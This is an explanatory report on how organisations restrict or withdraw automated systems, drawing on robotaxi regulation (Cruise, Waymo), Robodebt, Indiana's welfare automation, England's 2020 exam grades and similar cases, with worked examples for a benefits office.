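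The check depends on knowing which states are recoverable, meaning the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, the monitor computes which states it could lead to. If all of them are recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over while the system is still in a recoverable state. If the system starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor and the simple controller work correctly, the system stays safe however badly the complex controller behaves.

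For example, suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. The fallback takes time *τ* to react and then brakes with deceleration *a*. The car can still stop in time if its distance from the obstacle is greater than

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A slower fallback needs an earlier switch. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) that decelerates at 5 metres per second squared needs 62.5 metres for braking alone. A simple program that reacts in half a second has to take over at least 75 metres before the obstacle. A driver who needs 2.72 seconds has to be asked to take over about 131 metres before it, and one who needs ten seconds about 313 metres before it.

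Air France 447 was in a recoverable state when its autopilot disconnected, but its crew lost control. An early handover is therefore not enough if nobody has tested the fallback under realistic conditions. Spare copies of a system protect against broken hardware but not against software errors. The backup at the UK's air traffic company was a second copy of the complex program, so it contained the same error and failed too.

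### Comparing the handovers

| Setting | Notice | What people learned | Capacity afterwards | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | None | The consequences of the fault, not its cause | Two pilots, soon overwhelmed | Low altitude, with a known script |
| Automated driving | Usually seconds | That they had to take over | One driver for one car | One earlier takeover saves about a second |
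| UK air traffic control | About two hours before restrictions | A fault message that the expert didn't recognise | 60 plans an hour instead of about 800 | Staff usually corrected only a few plans |
| Knight Capital | 97 unread emails before the market opened | That positions were growing, but not why | Too few people to follow millions of orders | No procedure |

Most findings about reaction time are of little use to a benefits office, where a clerk can take three seconds longer to notice an alert without doing harm. A louder alarm won't help her read 300 files. Her office is much more like the air traffic company, which had hours to act but too few people to do the software's work.

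Even so, an office can waste hours. It should set deadlines for getting help, such as calling the software vendor after 30 minutes and the tax office after an hour, and name one person to make sure the calls happen. It should also word the alert so that a clerk can act on it. "Wage records have been missing since Monday" is more useful than a dozen messages about the claims that failed as a result.

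The crossbars on Air France 447 also suggest that if an office takes claims away from its software because the answers are unreliable, it should remove those answers from the clerks' screens. Otherwise clerks may keep following them, especially when busy. Once the office has repaired the software, a person should decide when its answers reappear.

The air traffic company's staff used their terminals to handle flights already in the air before flights that hadn't left. An office can also copy this order by having clerks first handle changes for people who already depend on a payment, such as a tenant whose rent has just gone up, and postpone routine renewals.

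Whether to stop the software before finding the fault depends on whether an hour of running it does more harm than an hour of stopping it. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its router kept running, and disconnecting it would have delayed some customers' orders. Stopping flight plans was far more disruptive than that. A benefits office can usually stop for a day or two without serious harm.

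An office can often set a strange claim aside for a clerk and move on to the next one instead of stopping everything. The air traffic company argued that its software couldn't safely do this, because it couldn't determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and later messages may depend on earlier ones. Benefit claims depend on each other much less. To limit the remaining risk, the office can set aside the first few strange claims and stop the software if, say, more than five appear in an hour.

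### How long a wrong decision stays recoverable

A similar calculation to the braking one works for an office, with time in the queue replacing the driver's reaction time. Suppose the housing-grant office's software wrongly refuses some claims with scanned documents, and an applicant will lose her flat if she doesn't get her money within eight weeks. The software decides 100 claims with scanned documents a week. Clerks can recheck 50 old claims a week on top of their other work, and a payment takes one more week to arrive.

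| When the office notices | Claims to recheck | Time to recheck them | Longest wait for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 weeks | 200 | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| After 3 weeks | 300 | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |

The applicant who waits longest is one whom the software refused on the first day and whose claim the clerks reach last. Each week of delay in noticing the fault adds three weeks to that wait, the week itself plus two more weeks of rechecking.

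If clerks start with the oldest claims, nobody waits more than seven weeks, even if the office takes three weeks to notice. Doubling the number of clerks who recheck claims would also keep waits to seven weeks, but it would cost much more than sorting the files by date. If neither measure is enough, the office can make provisional payments before the eight weeks run out.

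## What happened when California restricted robotaxis in steps?

A robotaxi crash can't be undone, whereas a benefits office can still pay a wrongly refused claim late. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, therefore has to decide how far to restrict a company before a serious crash happens. In 2023, the DMV had few options short of taking away the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. By November 2026 it had more precise powers, and it used one to take the robotaxis of Alphabet's Waymo off the state's freeways while leaving them on ordinary streets.

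### Half of Cruise's fleet

In August 2023 another agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides in San Francisco at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it worked out a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet with Cruise. CalMatters puts the fleet at 300 cars and reports that the DMV ordered the cut. The difference between the two accounts may be small, since Cruise had a strong reason to agree to the cut if it might otherwise have lost the use of its whole fleet.

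The DMV had used its stronger powers against only one other company, Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021. The federal recall that followed covered three vehicles, so stopping Pony.ai disrupted very little, whereas Cruise was carrying passengers around a large city every day.

Halving the fleet didn't make any single car safer. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is a fallback that normally reduces risk, but here it caused part of the harm.

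The August incidents had given no sign of this fault. If the DMV had tailored its restrictions to those incidents, for example by keeping Cruise's cars away from fire stations, the same crash could still have happened. A full suspension in August would have prevented the dragging, and a safety driver probably would have too.

### The disputed video

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. According to suspension notices seen by CalMatters, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and received the rest of the footage on 13 October.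 Cruise insisted it had shown the complete video several times. The California Highway Patrol, which also had representatives at the meeting, supported the DMV's account.

If the DMV couldn't trust Cruise's footage, it couldn't tell whether the fault affected a few unusual collisions or every trip, so reducing the fleet again would have been mostly guesswork.

The suspension grounded about 150 robotaxis in San Francisco, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The Utilities Commission separately barred Cruise from carrying passengers, even with a safety driver. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver. In late 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the company, and in February 2025 Cruise confirmed that its robotaxi service would not return. General Motors may have had other reasons, but the outcome helps explain why a regulator might want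 a milder option than suspension.

### The 2026 rules

The DMV gained milder powers on 28 April 2026. It can now reduce the number of cars in an area, shorten their operating hours, and bar them from driving in certain areas, on certain types of road or in certain kinds of weather. It can require a test driver or another staff member to be in the car. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists speed limits. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

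Local emergency officials can impose smaller restrictions themselves. If they mark an area as closed because of a fire, for example, the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

Companies must also gain authority in stages. A company has to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service with ordinary cars. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a particular kind of incident shows only that such incidents probably happen less than once every 17,000 miles. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so its fleet drives that far several times a day. Testing on this scale will reveal common faults, but many rarer ones will appear only after the company has its permit.

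The DMV therefore collects more data from companies that already have permits, including reports of cars that get stuck in traffic and need a person to move them. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. It seems odd to send police evidence through the company after the dispute over Cruise's video, though the DMV can at least request the car's video and data.

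### Waymo leaves the freeway, returns and leaves again

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The spring events below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. The number of entries into closed lanes in the autumn comes from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and the dates of Waymo's autumn restrictions come from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

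| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | How their authority changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into Phoenix construction zones six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day |
| 16 to 29 June | Received new software | Waymo began returning them to freeways on 25 June |
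| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed freeway lanes eight times | Waymo narrowed their scope on 6 November |
| 9 November | Entered closed freeway lanes three more times | Waymo added limits on 10 and 11 November, and the DMV banned driverless freeway operation on 11 November |

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. The cars may have returned to freeways about a month before most passengers did.

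The DMV's order also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. It covered Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), but Waymo could still test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

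The DMV has no power outside California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covered its entire fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles. Waymo owns the cars and can restrict them remotely, so none had to go to a garage. According to Tiền Phong, every car had received an interim remedy by 11 November. Rivers describes that remedy as removing the cars' ability to use freeways.

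### Why the DMV banned whole freeways

A ban on all freeway driving covers much more than the closed lanes where the fault occurred. But a rule that only kept the cars out of closed lanes would have depended on the software recognising those lanes, and the software often failed because it didn't recognise that a lane was closed.

Waymo's earlier measures had similar problems. After the Phoenix entries, it improved how its cars learned about and responded to freeway closures. Closures are easiest to handle when road authorities announce the work in advance, because the company can keep cars away. In May, cars drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard.

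The June update addressed both causes. It also made cars slow down if they might be in a construction zone and let remote assistants do more to help. In the autumn, cars again entered lanes that crews had closed with cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo changed where its cars could operate so that they would encounter fewer closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three cars drove into a coned-off work zone three days later.

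Freeways are a much easier boundary to enforce because they are on the map and don't move overnight. Likewise, if a benefits office's software misreads scanned payslips and can't tell which payslips are scans, the office would have to stop it from deciding any claim that includes a payslip.

The DMV could have tried something narrower, such as banning freeway driving only at night or letting Waymo carry passengers with a specialist in the car. A night ban would not have covered daytime roadworks or police slowing traffic in the afternoon. Using specialists would have been a more serious alternative, but Waymo would have needed enough of them for every freeway trip.

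The ban also caused fairly little disruption, because Waymo's cars could take ordinary streets instead. Passengers had slower trips, and KGO's *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026) reported that they could not ride to the airport during the May pause. But nobody had to take over thousands of unfinished trips, so California's experience is little help to an office that needs clerks to handle the claims it takes away from an AI system.

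Waymo has used tighter operating limits as a temporary fix before. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent repair, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April.

### Did Waymo return too early?

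Waymo began returning its cars to freeways 37 days after it took them off in May, and nine days after it started installing the new software. That looks too soon, because the cars later entered closed lanes again. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* had already argued in June that a service that can't reliably detect cones and closure signs was never ready for freeways.

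A longer wait might not have revealed the problem. The autumn entries in the recall began on 1 October, more than three months after the cars started to return. If the DMV had required a month without an entry, Waymo might have passed.

The number of closures the cars encountered is more informative than the number of days. If few cars used freeways in July, a month without entries would be weak evidence that the repair worked. The autumn entries also don't prove that the repair failed completely. Suppose the cars encountered 1,000 closures in the spring and entered 13, then encountered 10,000 in the autumn and entered 11. The entry rate would have fallen from 1.3% to about 0.1%, but road workers would still have been in danger. Without the real number of closures, an outsider can't tell how much the software improved.

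Waymo reacted quickly to clusters of entries. It met to review the Phoenix problem the day after five entries on 19 April, stopped freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes in May, and narrowed its scope the day after three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November. If those three are among the eight autumn entries, as the dates suggest, four or five others happened over the previous five weeks. None of the restrictions in the table followed those scattered entries. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". A trigger that adds up entries over several weeks could have caught the pattern earlier.

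A related concern is that Waymo relied on a software repair to correct how its cars behaved around school buses. Some cars stopped for a bus but drove on before it switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected car had received updated software by December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether that repair had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair.

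The repair may still have helped, since the cars may have met many more buses afterwards. But until Waymo knew whether it had, the company could have kept cars off streets near schools at the start and end of the school day. This would have been a small restriction that didn't depend on the cars recognising a bus's signals.

### A dangerous fault in a safe fleet

Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than comparable human drivers. These figures are compatible with the DMV's finding that the cars were a hazard on freeways.

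Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, and Waymo's cars would have 5. If 0.1% of that distance runs past freeway closures, and humans crash there at their usual rate, they would have an average of 0.1 serious crashes near closures. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers near closures, they would have one crash there and about six in total. The fleet would still have 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, despite being ten times as dangerous to people repairing the freeway.

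These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may be safer than human drivers near closures too. To find out, the DMV would need to know how often each enters closed lanes and how often such an entry causes a crash. The average safety record doesn't show either rate. Passengers had been able to take freeway trips for only part of the eight months before the end of June, so freeways probably contributed a small share of the 270 million miles. The figures also predate the autumn entries. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, points out that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so older miles may come from a different system.

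Waymo also stresses that the autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries, but with only 11 entries, that is only mildly reassuring. Even if 24% of such entries led to a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The real uncertainty is greater because several entries happened on the same day, perhaps at the same site, so their conditions may have been similar.

Critics can misuse totals as well. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes (about 94%) recorded in California by 19 November. But Waymo was the only company the Assembly's paper identified as running a commercial driverless service. Crash counts without miles driven don't show whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than other companies' cars.

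The cars' good average record is a strong reason to leave them on city streets, where they built most of it, but a weaker reason to let them drive past road crews, who face the risk without benefiting from the rides. The DMV's partial restriction follows this distinction fairly well.

The ban could still do harm. Some passengers who need a freeway will take a car with a human driver instead, and if Waymo's safety advantage also holds on open freeways, some of them will face a greater risk. This harm would grow the longer the ban lasts, so the ban is easier to justify for a few months while Waymo repairs the fault than for years after a successful repair.

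### Getting back on the freeway

By 30 November Waymo still had no permanent fix for the closed-lane fault. In early December, FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* covered the expansion of rides for unaccompanied teenagers and mentioned the freeway withdrawal but not a return. To get the California restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not given a timeline.

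"Reliably" should be measured per closure rather than per mile. By the 3/*n* rule, Waymo's cars would have to pass about 3,000 closures without entering any to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Fifty test cars that each passed ten closures a night could do this in six nights. But if the whole fleet then passed 3,000 closures a week, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean three entries a week, so the DMV would probably want a much lower rate.

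Waymo's specialists can gather this evidence without leaving the car to decide alone, but as in shadow operation, Waymo may not learn what the car would have done when a specialist is driving. If a specialist takes the wheel just before a closed lane, Waymo should count that as a possible entry unless a convincing simulation shows that the car would have stayed out. Waymo also needs to test varied closures, since passing the same row of cones 3,000 times would be little evidence of how the car would respond to a police car blocking a lane.

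Waymo could also limit how often its cars repeat a mistake. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, other drivers usually don't, but cars running the same software may all misread it in the same way. After the first entry, Waymo could automatically close that stretch of freeway to its fleet until a person had checked it. If each day's spring entries happened at one site, and far enough apart for the company to react, the closures would have prevented ten of the 13 entries. The other cars would have needed only a short detour.

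## What happened when governments pulled back automated decisions?

Passengers lost a little time when Waymo's cars left California's freeways, but withdrawing software that decides on benefits, debts or grades creates bigger problems. The government usually has to make those decisions another way, and the wrong decisions already made stay in force until someone changes them. Governments in the United States, England and Australia handled these problems very differently.

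| Case | What made the decisions | From warning to cut | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana's welfare applications | Call centres and strict document rules | About a year to stop expanding, two to end the contract | Local caseworkers, in a "hybrid" system |
| England's 2020 exam grades | A statistical model | Four days | Grades that teachers had already submitted |
| Australia's Robodebt | A fixed averaging rule | About three years | Other evidence of income |
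| Australia's job-seeker penalties | Fixed rules | Almost ten months | Nothing, because the penalties stopped |
| US immigration recruits | A tool that officials called AI | Apparently very little | People who read the résumés |

Indiana's system and the two Australian ones did not depend on machine learning. What these cases show about delay, staffing and repair probably applies to systems that do. The cases are less useful as a guide to finding faults, because a lawyer can read a fixed rule and compare it with the statute but can't do that with a trained model.

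### Indiana brings back its caseworkers

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications for food assistance (SNAP), cash assistance (TANF) and Medicaid, which is health insurance for people on low incomes. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Applicants had previously dealt with a local caseworker who knew their file. Now they applied online or by telephone and spoke to a different person each time. The state kept the right to make the final decision, but a single missing document could lead to a refusal, and the refusal notice didn't identify the mistake.

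*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) measures the system's effect by using its staggered introduction across Indiana. The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May. The state stopped the expansion in January 2009, which left 33 of its 92 counties with their old offices. Wu and Meyer compare changes in enrolment between counties with and without the system, leaving out the two most populous counties because they were too unlike the rest. For example, if enrolment went from 1,000 to 1,100 in the counties without the system and from 1,000 to 935 in the counties with it, the estimated effect would be a 15% fall.

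This method assumes that enrolment in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That is plausible because food assistance had followed almost the same path in both groups for 18 years. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM didn't handle, also changed by nearly the same amount in both groups.

| Programme | One year after automation | Four years after the system ended |
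|---|---|---|
| Food assistance | 15% lower | 3% lower (not significant) |
| Cash assistance | 24% lower | No difference |
| Medicaid | 4% lower | 2% lower |

Some of the damage may therefore have outlasted the system, but the Medicaid result is less certain than it looks in the table. When Wu and Meyer allowed for the same events affecting neighbouring counties, their average estimates for Medicaid were no longer statistically significant.

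The losses seem to have depended on how often people had to renew. Families on cash assistance renewed every six months, while people on Medicaid usually renewed once a year. Cash recipients were also poorer, which could have explained the difference in losses, so Wu and Meyer followed people who had been receiving all three benefits. Over three years, automation reduced this group's enrolment by 11.5% for cash assistance, 4.2% for food assistance and almost nothing for Medicaid. Because these were the same people, the programmes' procedures probably mattered more than who was enrolled. If federal rules allowed it, Indiana might have protected many of them by postponing renewals until it had enough caseworkers.

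The system achieved part of its purpose. The share of food-assistance cases with overpayments fell sharply compared with the rest of the country, and the applicants it deterred tended to be better off. But the existing recipients who dropped out because of it tended to be poorer and were more often disabled than those who would have left anyway.

Indiana could have measured an early warning sign. Six months after the first 12 counties switched, the share of their residents on food assistance had fallen by 10%. The state added 20 more counties a month later. In the later counties, the same share fell by 3% or less over six months, but by then the recession was increasing applications everywhere. An agency that watched only its own totals could have mistaken the smaller drop for an improvement in the system. It needed to compare the switched counties with those that still had caseworkers. Introducing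 a system in stages makes this comparison possible, which is a good reason to do it.

In July 2009 Indiana and IBM agreed on a plan to correct the problems, and in December the state ended the contract and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices. Food-assistance enrolment had started to recover around the time of the plan, and the recovery slowed after IBM left. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of bringing back caseworkers from that of the earlier repairs.

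### England replaces its grades in four days

England cancelled its summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic and asked teachers to estimate their students' grades. Ofqual, the exam regulator, acknowledged in *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) that the estimates for A levels, the exams usually taken at 18, appeared to be about 12% too optimistic.

Ofqual therefore adjusted them with a statistical model. For each subject at each school, the model calculated a spread of grades from the school's past results and this year's students' earlier attainment. Teachers' rankings then determined who got which grade. If the model allowed a class two A grades, the student ranked third couldn't get one, however good she was.

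According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model lowered 39.1% of A-level grades, raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged. About two thirds of students had at least one grade lowered, because most take several A levels.

Ofqual sensibly exempted very small classes from the model because they had too little data for a reliable adjustment, so their students kept their teachers' grades. But small classes are much more common at private schools, where they accounted for about 8% of A-level entries, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges, the large state colleges for students aged 16 to 18. When the model's results came out, the share of A grades or better had risen by 5.4 percentage points at private schools and by 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual's own analysis found no systematic bias against disadvantaged students, and small classes may not explain the whole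 difference. Even so, an office that exempts some cases from its software should check who gets the exemption.

Students received their grades on 13 August. On 17 August Ofqual gave everyone the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. It could move this fast because it already had a teacher's grade for every student. Unlike Indiana, which had to rebuild local offices, Ofqual only had to publish different grades.

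The fallback to teachers' estimates had its own fault, grade inflation, which Ofqual already knew about. The share of grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. Almost all of this increase came from the teachers' estimates, since 97.8% of final grades matched them.

Grades stayed high after the emergency ended. When teachers decided grades again in 2021, 19.1% were A*, the top grade, compared with 7.7% in 2019, according to Schools Week's *A-level results 2026* (Whittaker, 2026). Exams returned in 2022, and Ofqual set grading midway between 2019 and 2021, then moved it closer to the old standard in 2023. In 2026, 9.6% of grades were A*, and Whittaker reports that 28.3% were A or A*. FFT Education Datalab's *A level, T level and other Level 3 results 2026* (2026) puts the share of top grades about three percentage points above its pre-pandemic level. Some of that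 gap may have other causes, but bringing grades down took much longer than raising them.

Giving everyone the higher grade reduces the value of an A earned under a stricter standard, because universities and employers use grades to compare people. Paying a wrongly refused benefits claim doesn't have this problem, because one household's payment doesn't make another's worth less.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* finds that regulators did little to check individual results before publication and relied on appeals to catch problems. If Ofqual had checked the 1% of A-level grades where the model and the teacher differed most, its staff would have had to review about 7,200 grades. This would probably have caught some of the worst cases, but it wouldn't have satisfied students who objected to a grade that depended on their school's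 history. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and had to reissue their grades too.

The statistics regulator also worried that public bodies would now avoid useful models. The education secretary said in January 2021 that "we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms." That year had the highest share of A* grades.

### Robodebt stops in two steps

Australia's Robodebt lasted for years even though its fault was much easier to find. It began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia, which now pays benefits. The scheme looked for benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It often spread a person's income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits, according to Austaxpolicy. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

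The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, did not give accurate results or comply with social security law. The scheme was heavily criticised in public by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. Meanwhile, tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government admitted that the debts were unlawful only when Deanna Amato's test case in the Federal Court forced it to.

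In its narrow November 2019 cut, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based *solely* on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based *wholly or partly* on averaging. The 2019 rule would still have allowed a debt based on payslips for half the year and averages for the other half, but the 2020 change cancelled such debts.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, and the settlement was A$1.2 billion. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

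### A discretion that nobody programmed

A few years later, another Australian system lost its legal basis because its software wasn't updated when the law changed. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers on benefits must complete certain tasks, such as attending appointments, or risk losing their payments. In 2022 parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel a payment. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody added a step for officials to use this discretion, and the software kept cancelling payments automatically once it had recorded a failure to comply.

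In these decisions, officials considered whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse, but once they had decided she didn't, neither they nor the software considered whether to cancel her payment. A government that wants to restore human judgment therefore has to specify which question the person must answer, because carefully answering a different question doesn't make the decision lawful.

The error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers found it while advising on something else. The employment department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised the delay. Anyone who compared the software's steps with the new law could have seen the difference, so the department couldn't blame an opaque algorithm.

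The cuts then widened as reviewers found more faults. Antipoverty Centre's *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties* notes that the department admitted in November 2024 that about 1,000 people were affected. In March 2025 it paused more types of penalty but left temporary payment suspensions in place. The welfare council ACOSS said the newly found failures affected more than 10,000 people. It reasonably objected to another partial cut and wanted the whole framework scrapped, partly because the department's estimate of the problem had just grown tenfold.

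These pauses needed no replacement staff. When an agency stops its software from imposing penalties, the government loses some ability to enforce its rules, but job seekers keep their payments and nobody is left waiting for an answer. Stopping software from approving claims, by contrast, leaves applicants without money until a clerk is free. An agency that isn't sure whether a penalty is lawful can pause it quickly, so it has little excuse for taking ten months.

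The department planned to bring penalties back in stages. According to Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), it intended to restart two kinds of decision on 26 October 2026, provided that the software passed its tests. These were suspending payments when someone refuses suitable work and cancelling payments when someone fails to get back in touch within four weeks of a notice. Other penalties were to wait until early 2027 because they first needed safeguards for human decisions. The Australian Greens criticised the plan in *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026).

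Duggan's conditions required the department to establish that each step followed the law, rather than pass the kind of error-rate test that suits inaccurate software. No number of problem-free cancellations could have shown that the steps were lawful. The department could also have published how many cancellations officials stopped after the restart. If officials have real discretion but almost never use it, the old problem may have returned.

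### Recruits sent to the wrong course

In autumn 2025 the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, used an AI tool to pick out recruits who had already worked in law enforcement. Those recruits needed only four weeks of online training, while others needed eight weeks at an academy. Two unnamed officials told NBC News that the tool put anyone with "officer" in their résumé on the short course, including people who had written that they hoped to become an ICE officer, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*.

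This mistake is typical of a crude keyword rule, whatever technology the tool used. The agency started reading new recruits' résumés by hand and recalled some of them for training. The officials didn't know how many recruits had been trained improperly, or how many had already started making arrests. They said field offices provide further training before officers go out.

Manual review could fix the sorting, but it would still send experienced recruits to the short course, which had its own problems. According to CBS News' *ICE weakened training requirements for new recruits as it ramped up hiring*, the inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security found that 3,516 recruits with police experience had completed an online programme, some in under two hours, with unlimited attempts at the exams.

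### Why some governments moved faster

Ofqual reversed its decision in four days, while the Australian government took about three years to limit Robodebt. Robodebt's income averaging was far simpler than Ofqual's grading model, so greater transparency doesn't explain why Ofqual acted faster.

Students all got their results on the same morning and could immediately compare them with their teachers' expectations. People who received Robodebt letters were more isolated, and each had to work out whether their own debt was wrong. Errors in grades brought the government no money, whereas it claimed A$1.73 billion in debts through Robodebt. Ofqual also had another set of grades ready to use.

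Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. The lack of a fallback is a weak explanation for Robodebt, since the agency could have stopped sending letters without hiring anyone. Money and the embarrassment of admitting that years of debts were unlawful seem more likely obstacles in that case. An organisation can reduce the isolation by publishing how many decisions its software makes each month and how many people successfully challenge them. A recipient who sees that tribunals keep rejecting the same calculation has more reason to challenge her own debt.

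### What to do about decisions already made

Restricting a system prevents new mistakes but doesn't undo old ones. A government first has to decide whether to keep enforcing them.

Freezing enforcement is usually the right first step. Suppose an agency doubts 1,000 debts of €2,000 each, and half turn out to be genuine. If it freezes them all for a year, the delay to the genuine debts costs about €40,000 at 4% interest, plus whatever it can no longer collect. If it keeps collecting, it takes €1 million from people who owe nothing. But a freeze doesn't return money already collected or help people whose applications the agency refused.

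The agency can reopen every refusal or only those of people who ask. Suppose the housing-grant office's software made 4,500 refusals over two years. Of these, 300 (150 a year) were wrong, and each wrong refusal cost the applicant €2,000 on average. Clerks can recheck 50 old files a week at €40 each. If the office writes to everyone it refused, perhaps 40% of those wrongly refused and 10% of the others will ask for a review.

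| Choice | Files to read | Time | Staff cost | People repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen every refusal | 4,500 | 90 weeks | €180,000 | 300 |
| Reopen on request | 540 | 11 weeks | €21,600 | 120 |

Reopening files on request is much cheaper, but leaves 180 people without money they were entitled to. Reading the other 3,960 files would cost €880 for each of the 180, well below the €2,000 each is owed. The office should therefore start with people who ask, since they may need the money most urgently, and then read the remaining files. People who don't respond may have moved, may not understand the letter, or may no longer want to deal with the office.

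If the office kept the information behind each decision, it may be able to avoid most of this work by running the repaired software on all 4,500 refusals and sending clerks only the files where the answer changes. If 400 answers changed, clerks would need eight weeks. They should also read a random sample of the unchanged refusals, in case the repair missed something.

Sometimes an agency can cancel a whole class of decisions without reading any files, as Australia did with debts based on averaging. Reviewing the cases of the 381,000 people who had paid, at two hours each, would have taken about 450 staff a full year. Some people whose debts the government cancelled probably had received too much in benefits. Letting them keep the money seems acceptable because it allowed the others to be repaid sooner, especially as the government had no lawful basis for its calculation. This option requires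 a record of how the agency reached each decision, which any office can start keeping before something goes wrong.

### Who has to prove what

The evidence an office requires can matter as much as which cases it reopens. Suppose the housing office reopens claims on request but asks for payslips from the time of the refusal. If 120 of the 300 wrongly refused people ask, and only 60% of them can find their payslips, the office would repay 72 people. Such records can be years old, as in Robodebt, which reached back to 2010–11.

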